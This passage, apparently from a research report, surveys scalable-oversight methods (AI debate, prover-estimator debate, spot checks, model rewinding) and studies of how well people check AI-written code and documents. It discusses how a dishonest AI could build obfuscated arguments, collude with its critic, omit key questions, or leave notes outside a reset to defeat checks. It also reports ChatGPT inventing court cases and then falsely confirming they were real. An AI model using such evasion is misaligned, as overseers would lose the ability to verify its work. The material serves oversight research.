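Brown-Cohen and colleagues model such a task as a computation that can query an *oracle*, a source of answers that anyone can query but whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle might be a human judge or a large database. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A program can do the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so the program queries the oracle and uses the answer.

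A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true whichever oracle the prover and verifier can both query. IP = PSPACE, the theorem about questioning a single powerful prover, does not relativize. Its proof relies on sum-check, which can't handle questions that only a human judge can answer. No other protocol could take its place, as a short argument shows. Suppose the claim is that the judge would answer "fine" to all of 2³⁰⁰ possible questions, and the verifier can put only 1,000 questions to the judge:

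1. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
2. The verifier asks so few of the questions that there must be one it almost never asks.
3. Now suppose the judge's answer to that question is "bad" and everything else is the same. The claim is false, but a lying prover can send the same messages as before.
4. The verifier could notice the difference only by asking that one question, so it almost always accepts the false claim.

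Sum-check avoids this problem because changing a formula's value at one combination of 0s and 1s also changes its value at almost every combination of other numbers. A lawyer can change their opinion of one clause without changing their opinion of the others.

The PCP theorem doesn't relativize either. Guan and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which concluded that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team reasons that people can answer questions but nobody can write a person down as a formula. This is a rule of thumb for work that people have to judge. It doesn't apply to a proof assistant, whose rules anyone can write out in full.

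### Settling a dispute at a single step

A second AI makes the problem much easier, because it can tell the verifier which question to ask. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs against each other. The AIs take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

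*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. One AI writes the code, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version in a minute and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the code.

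For an exact computation of about a million steps, the debate can go like this:

1. The AI defending the result states what the computer's memory contained halfway through.
2. The critic picks the half that it says contains an error.
3. They do the same with that half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left.
4. The judge checks that step.

If the result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, whatever midpoint the defender claims, so an honest critic who knows the right computation can always pick a bad half. If the result is right and the defender is honest, there is no bad half to pick. The judge only considers a step that could occur in the computation, so the method works with any oracle. A computation of 2ⁿ steps takes *n* rounds, and if it uses a polynomial amount of memory, the debaters can write down the midpoints, so debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

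However, the verifier now relies on one of the AIs. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the two must have similar abilities and good reason to oppose each other, and one of them must tell the truth. The 2018 proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true of some subjects and not others. If two hostile AIs cooperate, the critic can point to a correct step instead of a flawed one.

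### Debaters with limited computing power

In the original theory, an honest debater may have to work through exponentially many steps to know which half to pick, and no real AI could do that. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest side does little more work than the computation itself takes. One AI writes out every step, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is, and the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For the contract, the critic would name one bad clause and the lawyer would read it.

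The protocol can also allow for judges who disagree. In the caffeine review, the first AI might leave out a study and estimate that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the second AI objects, a sample of people judge the study, and the first AI wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long computation, so the theorem limits how sensitive the final result may be to them. If each answer's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K*δ, for some constant *K*.

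The number of judgements then grows with *K*², not with the length of the computation. But with the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, settling one disputed step still takes about 20 million judgements.

The AI must also be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. For a large program, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

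### Flaws that neither side can find

To keep the argument short, the debaters can write out only the parts they disagree about. One AI splits its claim into sub-claims, the other disputes one of these, and the first AI splits that one further. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found a serious weakness in this approach when they tested it with human debaters. A dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

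They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the same kind as RSA-896. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A liar who says it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these is false. To tell which, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors lie, and always choosing correctly would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dispute will almost certainly end at a small range of numbers that contains no factor, and the liar will win.

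Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone, because a judge can see that failing to find a factor of a huge number means little. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these were much harder to tell from honest ones. To make one, the liar chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. The liar doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step holds up, and a debater who insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is also what the judge sees when a dishonest critic attacks an honest argument.

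They concluded that debate can support a long argument only if someone could find a flaw by searching at random, or if the argument would survive a few flaws. These conditions exclude much of what experts know. Long experience may justify an expert in being 90% confident of something, even if the expert can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. If an AI's knowledge is like that, its users may have to take a correct answer on trust even when the AI tries to explain it.

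### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of 2025, doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, states how likely various claims are to be true:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few sub-claims and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
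3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. The prover wins its bet if these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it predicted.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and this decides the prover's final bet.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the claim at *X* as before. The estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each of the two sub-claims has a 50% chance of being the false one. These probabilities are consistent. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't tell which probability is too high, and its bets gain nothing on average.

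But a dishonest estimator can treat a correct proof in the same way. It can claim that one of the proof's 100 steps is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. Every step is right, but whichever step the prover picks, it can show only that the estimator was off by one percentage point. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on every part being right. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

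For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. To overturn this claim, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which would leave the two sides level. If each favourable study has a chance ε of being wrong, the probability that the majority fails is at most 4ε, so ρ = 4. For a proof in which every sub-claim must hold, ρ equals the number of sub-claims.

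The value of ρ greatly affects how many debates training needs. Suppose there are five rounds with ten sub-claims each, or 100,000 small questions. If ρ = 4, training needs on the order of 1,000 (4⁵) debates before the rewards clearly favour honesty. If ρ = 10, as it is for a proof, training needs on the order of 100,000 debates, so the method saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for the rest.

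They also report an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability by the probability of each sub-claim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer, so the user loses something useful but doesn't accept a false claim as a result.

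The guarantee against lying has limits too. The theorem guarantees that for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average gains from lying small and needs only moderately more computing power. The extra computing grows by a factor of eight or more with each additional sub-claim per round, so each round can have only a few sub-claims. Nobody can run the procedure that the proof uses to construct the estimator, because it requires the right answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so it gives the AIs a reason to learn to answer correctly but doesn't show a user whether a particular answer is right. UK AISI lists further open problems, such as letting the AIs answer each other's arguments again.

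### Spot checks with one untrusted AI

Someone who doesn't trust any AI can't assume that one of two debaters is honest. In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient protocol with a single prover works for every computation that uses an oracle. This is because, as *How to Avoid Debate* explains, the verifier has to check every one of the oracle's answers if they are unrelated to each other and the result depends on all of them being right.

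The same paper, by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, shows that spot checks are still enough if a computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose an AI writes a report that rests on 1,000 judgements, and its conclusion would survive any 50 errors. The user can check it as follows:

1. The AI lists all 1,000 questions with its answers, and can't change them afterwards.
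2. A program confirms that the conclusion follows from those answers.
3. The user picks 90 of the questions at random and has a person answer them.
4. The user rejects the report if any of the 90 answers differs from the AI's.

If the conclusion is false, more than 50 of the AI's 1,000 answers (5%) must be wrong. Each check then has a less than 95% chance of finding a right answer, so the chance that all 90 checks miss the errors is less than 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099, or under 1%. If the report rested on a million judgements and its conclusion could still hold with 5% of them wrong, 90 checks would still be enough.

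Now suppose a single error can flip the conclusion, as with "none of the 1,000 clauses in this contract harms the client". A hostile AI needs to lie about only one clause. A lawyer who checks 90 clauses at random will miss the lie 91% of the time. One who checks 990 will still miss it 1% of the time, so the lawyer has to check all 1,000 to be sure.

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people are the judges, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. A majority vote protects against careless judges, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks the contract needs. If 11 lawyers judge each clause, there are 11,000 answers, and the AI has to misreport only six of them to hide a clause that all 11 consider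 harmful. The user would have to check about 5,900 answers to have a 99% chance of catching this, which is more work than having one lawyer read the whole contract.

The worked example is also simpler than many real tasks, because its questions are fixed in advance. In the caffeine review, the answer about one study can decide what to ask next, so a false early answer can change the later questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocols handle this by making the AI commit to its answers at each stage and then prove that it worked out the later questions correctly. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a protocol for databases encoded as a polynomial, like the formulas in sum-check. This protocol needs only one query and doesn't require the computation to be robust, but it relies on cryptography, and nobody knows how to encode human judgement as a polynomial.

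### Rewinding the model

In October 2026 Guan and colleagues reduced the resources these checks need by resetting the AI model between questions, which a user can't do to a person. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

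Restoring the AI to an earlier state removes the need for the fingerprints that succinct arguments use to stop a prover from changing its proof. The AI computes a long encoded record of its work but doesn't send it. To read each place in the record, the verifier restores the AI to the moment when it finished the record and asks for that place. The protocol doesn't depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it is sound even if the AI has unlimited computing power. For a computation that can tolerate errors in a fraction ε of the oracle's answers, the number of judgements grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But the protocol fails if the AI can leave itself notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, such as a file on another computer.

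Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six of its pixels and is right about 59% of the time. They modelled it on the judge in an experiment from the 2018 debate paper. The computation gives the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and takes a majority vote on whether the digit is, for example, a 5. For the typical image, the result would stay the same even if about 31% of the answers were wrong.

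The number of votes ranged from 256 to about 67 million (2²⁶). The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries across this range, whereas computing the result directly takes one query per vote. With 76 queries, the chance of accepting a false result is less than one in a trillion, since 0.69⁷⁶ is about 6 × 10⁻¹³. If the result could tolerate errors in only 5% of the answers, the same certainty would take about 550 queries.

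The verifier took less total time than the direct computation only above about seven million votes. At the largest size, the verifier took 12% as long as the direct computation, while the AI's side took about 60 times as long. The protocol might compare better in practice, because each query in the test was a quick table lookup. If every query took a lawyer ten minutes, 76 queries would take less than 13 hours and 67 million would take about 1,300 years.

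The test was also easy. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the result was fairly robust, and they point out that a user could estimate a simple majority without any AI by sampling about as many votes. The protocol is useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions, but the experiment didn't include such a case.

### The right small questions and the right answers

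All of these methods work only if the task breaks down into small questions that a person can answer. Part of the river plan does, since an engineer can judge whether the rock at one dam site is sound, and a hydrologist can judge one estimate of flood levels. But nobody has a list of small questions whose answers would settle whether the people of the basin will be better off in twenty years. The AI could propose a list, but a hostile AI might leave out the question that would reveal the plan's flaw. Spot checks would not catch the omission, because they test only the answers to listed questions. The user still has to decide whether the list is complete, which is the same problem as checking a specification.

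The judge must also be right about the small questions. The theorems on spot checks define the oracle's answer as correct, so robustness protects the user if the AI misreports what people would say, but not necessarily if those people are wrong. Suppose the report's conclusion would survive any 50 errors, and the judge would be wrong about 30 of the 1,000 questions. That leaves room for only 20 further errors by the AI, so the user needs about 230 checks instead of 90.

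If the judge would be wrong about more than 50 questions, the conclusion may be false even if the AI's answers match the judge's every time. More checks would not help, nor would asking more people if they all make the same mistake, such as approving whatever sounds optimistic. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions wrongly. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still lists "good human input" among the things that debate needs, together with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

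## Measuring how well people check AI-written code

Debate and spot checks work only if people usually judge the small questions correctly. Researchers have measured how often people do this for computer programs. Programmers usually check each other's work through a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code. A reviewer reads the change and either merges it into the project or sends it back. On public projects, the people who decide are called maintainers.

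### Reading speed and defects found

Reading code was an effective way to find defects long before AI wrote code. According to IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast*, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory reported in 1987 that people found about 3.3 defects per hour by inspecting code and 1.8 per hour by testing it.

Reviewers have to read code slowly to find its defects. According to a summary of review advice on Cacher, they find the most when they read fewer than 300 lines per hour. Above 500, they miss a significant share of the defects, and after 90 minutes they find far fewer. At 300 lines per hour, a 90-minute sitting covers about 450 lines, so a change of 2,000 lines needs five sittings. In a large case study that CM Crossroads describes, reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change was longer than 200 lines. The more likely reason is that the reviewers got tired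 or hurried, though long changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find.

### The time it takes to work with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. The trial tested whether AI still saves time after counting the time people spend checking and repairing its work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large public projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task.

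With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, more than half of the extra time, although the developers also spent less time writing code themselves.

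The trial used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
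| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

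*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer AI helped most.

### How many errors reviewers catch

These trials measured time but not how many errors the developers overlooked. To measure that, researchers need code whose errors they already know. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Each function came with an AI-written *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated condition. An assertion is a small specification, so the programmers were doing the job a proof assistant leaves to its user.

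They recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. If 20 of 100 assertions were wrong, a programmer checking at these rates would accept 59 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 incorrect ones. Checking would therefore lower the share of wrong assertions only slightly, from 20% to about 15% of those accepted, and would take several minutes per error caught.

The programmers also couldn't tell when they had made a mistake. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent an average of 97 seconds. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

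In the hardest case, a function takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The wrong assertion keeps the repeats from the first list, so it requires [1, 1] and fails when the function correctly returns [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, although running the assertion on those two lists would have revealed it immediately.

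This case matters more than the average if the author is hostile. An author who can find errors like this one gets about nine in ten of them past a reader, so the check's soundness error is at least about 90%. The wrong assertions in the experiment were ordinary mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not designed to deceive.

Programmers were no more accurate with a comment describing the assertion than without one. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, they were less accurate than without a comment (54.3% versus 62.7%) but more confident. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The developers did best when they could compare the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases, and were wrong in seven of those.

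Believing that AI wrote the code makes reviewers spend longer on it, but may not make them more thorough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. However, their eyes moved in equally long jumps whether or not a passage was labelled, which suggests that they read the labelled code no more closely. The files contained planted faults, but the study didn't measure how many of them the reviewers found.

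A label saying who wrote a piece of code can change which code people choose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, and all of them passed the relevant tests. After each choice, participants were falsely told that a person had written one of the two fixes. Most ignored this, but some switched to the fix labeled as human-written. Reviewers can reasonably give weight to who wrote something, but those who switched relied on a false claim about authorship that they couldn't check.

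Most people don't read AI-written code thoroughly in ordinary work. In a survey of 116 people reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and the other 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (a correlation of −0.53), but the survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits.

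People do better when they can keep working on the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers planted small, plausible bugs in some of the AI code given to 917 students. Students solved the problem in 89.57% of all 2,636 sessions, including those without a planted bug. This figure counts solved problems rather than bugs spotted by reading, so it doesn't contradict the 49% above.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

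Running code is usually the easiest way to check it, and AI developers often measure progress by how many tests a model's code passes. *SWE-bench Verified* is a benchmark of 500 real problems from public Python projects. For each problem, a model writes a *patch*, a code change meant to solve it, and an automatic grader runs tests on the patch.

METR (2026) reported in March on whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

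The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so even experts judging short changes to their own projects often disagree with earlier decisions. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

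- **Core functionality.** The patch didn't properly solve the problem, even though it passed the tests.
- **Damage elsewhere.** It solved the problem but broke other code in the project.
- **Code quality.** It worked, but it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

More or better tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds. Poor code quality is different, because a program can give the right result on every input and still be hard to understand and change. Someone has to read the code, or use a tool that does, to judge its quality.

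The difference is large when METR converts it into task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had about an even chance of passing the tests on problems that take a person 50 minutes. Problems had to be as short as about 8 minutes for it to have the same chance of satisfying the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are rough.

The study probably makes AI code look worse than it would in normal use. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR also thinks better instructions would fix many of the quality problems, and the models are at least a year older than today's. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally require tests.

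### Security flaws that ordinary tests miss

Ordinary tests mostly try the inputs a normal user would send, but an attacker looks for unusual ones. A program that opens files from one folder may work correctly until someone enters a file name that leads to another folder. This flaw, called path traversal, is among the most common in agents' security fixes, according to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026). *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark called BaxBench, in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-written server programs that otherwise worked correctly.

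Automatic scanners can miss such flaws too. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of weakness, on AI-generated code from public projects. It flagged nothing in 87.9% of the code. But in *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL missed all 90 vulnerabilities that researchers had proved to exist in AI-written code, so a clean scan doesn't show that the code is safe.

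AI reviewers find more. The best one in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) caught 78.1% of 265 code changes that had introduced a vulnerability. A formal proof like those for the 123 software libraries can rule out a whole type of flaw, but only if someone has specified that type.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

AI agents now write and submit whole pull requests, so researchers can also study how people check AI code outside experiments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on public projects. About 61% had no recorded review. A person took part in reviewing only 16%, and the other reviewed pull requests were reviewed only by AI systems.

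These figures suggest that people hardly check AI code, but they say more about the projects than about the authors. Some projects in the data received pull requests from both agents and people, and there the two groups look much more alike:

| | By AI agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| A person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
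| Human comments that were instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

The last row shows the main difference. A quarter of people's comments on agents' work told an AI agent what to do next, so taking part in a review doesn't always mean judging the code. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because the person who gave the agent its task may have read it first.

Many merges happen too quickly for anyone to read much code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes a sample in which 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes, some perhaps automatically. At 300 lines per hour, a person can read 30 lines in that time, enough only for a small fix. When a pull request drew a review or comment, the median time was 2.2 hours. Review coverage may be improving, since *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports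 a steady fall in the share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviews.

A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of quality. According to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives rates between 43.3% and 91.5% for seven agents, but warns that some agents merge their own work. Rejections can be equally uninformative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 agent pull requests that projects had closed without merging. A third of those rejections had no visible reason.

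Later defects would be better evidence, but they are hard to trace. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) looked for changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix", then traced each problem to the earlier change that caused it. It did not find a higher risk of defects in agents' contributions. This is good news about bugs that show up in use, but the method counts only those that someone has already found and fixed, so it misses security holes that nobody has noticed.

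### More code for the same reviewers

AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of people who can review it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied public projects and found that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software. According to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), the paper reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases for the most independent agents. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in the overall process, so cheaper AI work doesn't remove much of the need for human work.

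The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton tracked firms through the software analytics company Jellyfish. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that after 718 firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not finish significantly more tasks. Reviewers asked for almost twice as many changes per pull request, even though the pull requests were no larger. This suggests the drafts were worse, but some firms may also have tightened their rules after outages.

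*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a paper reporting that over a year at Meta, the lines in each change submitted by a person rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases would roughly triple the lines per developer. The share of changes that reviewers looked at within a day fell. The median pull request also reportedly grew by 64% across customers of DX, but the only source for this is DX itself, which employs Houck and sells tools for measuring developers' work.

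Each pull request can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers reported that people who submit AI code don't always take responsibility for it, which leaves reviewers with more to check. Developers who used AI to help with reviews had no less difficulty keeping up.

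Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% of 377 surveyed engineers and managers said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey.

### How much cheaper it is to check code than to write it

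METR's trials give the best estimate of how much work people save by checking AI code instead of writing their own. If developers could hand every task to an AI and checking took a tenth as long as writing, tasks would take about 90% less time. The measured saving in late 2025 was between 4% and 18%, and could have been zero. However, the developers did not hand over every task completely, and they kept some of the tasks on which AI helped most out of the trials. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. So the ratio of writing time to checking time may reach ten to one for some tasks, but it was close to one for most of the tasks METR measured, compared with a ratio of about a billion to one for finding and checking the factors of RSA-896.

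Today's models make fewer mistakes, so people spend less time on repairs, but people don't read any faster. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so reading is a growing share of the remaining human work. If a team's code output grew by 741%, as in the figures for public projects, and its reviewers worked the same hours, a reviewer who used to cover 300 lines an hour would have to cover about 2,500 to read everything. That is five times the speed above which reviewers start to miss a significant share of defects.

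How far users can rely on AI-written code therefore depends on which failures worry them. If a test can trigger a failure, they can check for it with little effort and without reading the code, however long it is. But someone usually has to read the code, or trust a tool that does, to judge whether it will be easy to maintain or whether an unusual input could open a security hole. Reading the code may take almost as long as writing it, and the reader may still miss the flaw.

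## Measuring how well people check AI-written documents

Users can often run a program to see whether it works, but someone has to read a legal brief, a council briefing or a research proposal to check it. Reading a document involves several separate checks, and some take far longer than others.

### The parts of a review

Suppose an AI writes a 20-page briefing on flood risk in the river basin, with 60 citations. A council officer who wants to rely on it has five things to check:

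| Question | How the officer can check | Quick certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited works exist? | Look each one up | Yes, a working link or catalogue number |
| Do they support the text? | Find the passage and read around it | Partly, an exact quotation with its page |
| Are the calculations right? | Repeat them | Yes, the data and the formula |
| Does the reasoning hold? | Trace each conclusion back to its evidence and assumptions | Not usually |
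| Is anything important missing? | Search outside the document | No |

If the briefing says that yearly flood damage rose by 20%, from $40 million to $50 million, a reader can calculate from those figures that the rise was 25%, but not whether the $40 million is correct. Similarly, a quotation can match its source word for word but leave out the next sentence, where the source's author retracts the statement.

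Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, explains why reasoning takes longer to check. Reviewers can often form a first opinion of whether a scientific paper is new and important from its abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. To judge whether the evidence supports the claims, they have to find the main claims, locate the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, and test every connection. A human author has most of this structure in mind but writes down only part of it, so each reader has to rebuild it. An AI may write fluent prose with no such structure behind it.

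Omissions are even harder to find, but they are easy to confirm. If the briefing leaves out the one survey that found cracks in a levee, every sentence in it may still be true, and the officer could follow all 60 citations without noticing a problem. An engineer who knows about the survey can prove the omission in a minute by producing the survey.

### Invented citations

Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a court case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them. In 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings.

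These lawyers could have done the check, but they skipped it or asked the same AI system to confirm its own output. A system that invents cases can also falsely confirm that they are real. The known incidents don't show how often lawyers skip the check, since nobody counts the invented cases that lawyers remove before filing. They also overrepresent invented cases, which are the easiest error to expose. A real case cited for a point it doesn't support can get past everyone who only checks that it exists.

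### Experts comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how experts judge whole documents. It is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations that produce work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled versions of the work, and ranked the versions. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the human version in 47.6% of comparisons. That score is more than a year old, but the study also shows how reliable the graders were and how long they took.

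Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If one version is always better and the experts make mistakes independently, each picks the better version about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.7. This estimate is rough, because two versions can be equally good and the experts can share a bias. An automated grader agreed with the experts nearly as often, 66% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. The most common verdict was that it was usable but worse. Around 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

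A cautious user most needs to know how often an expert would miss one of those catastrophic errors. GDPval can't measure this, because nobody planted errors in the documents and counted how many the graders found. If no grader noticed a mistake, it didn't affect the score.

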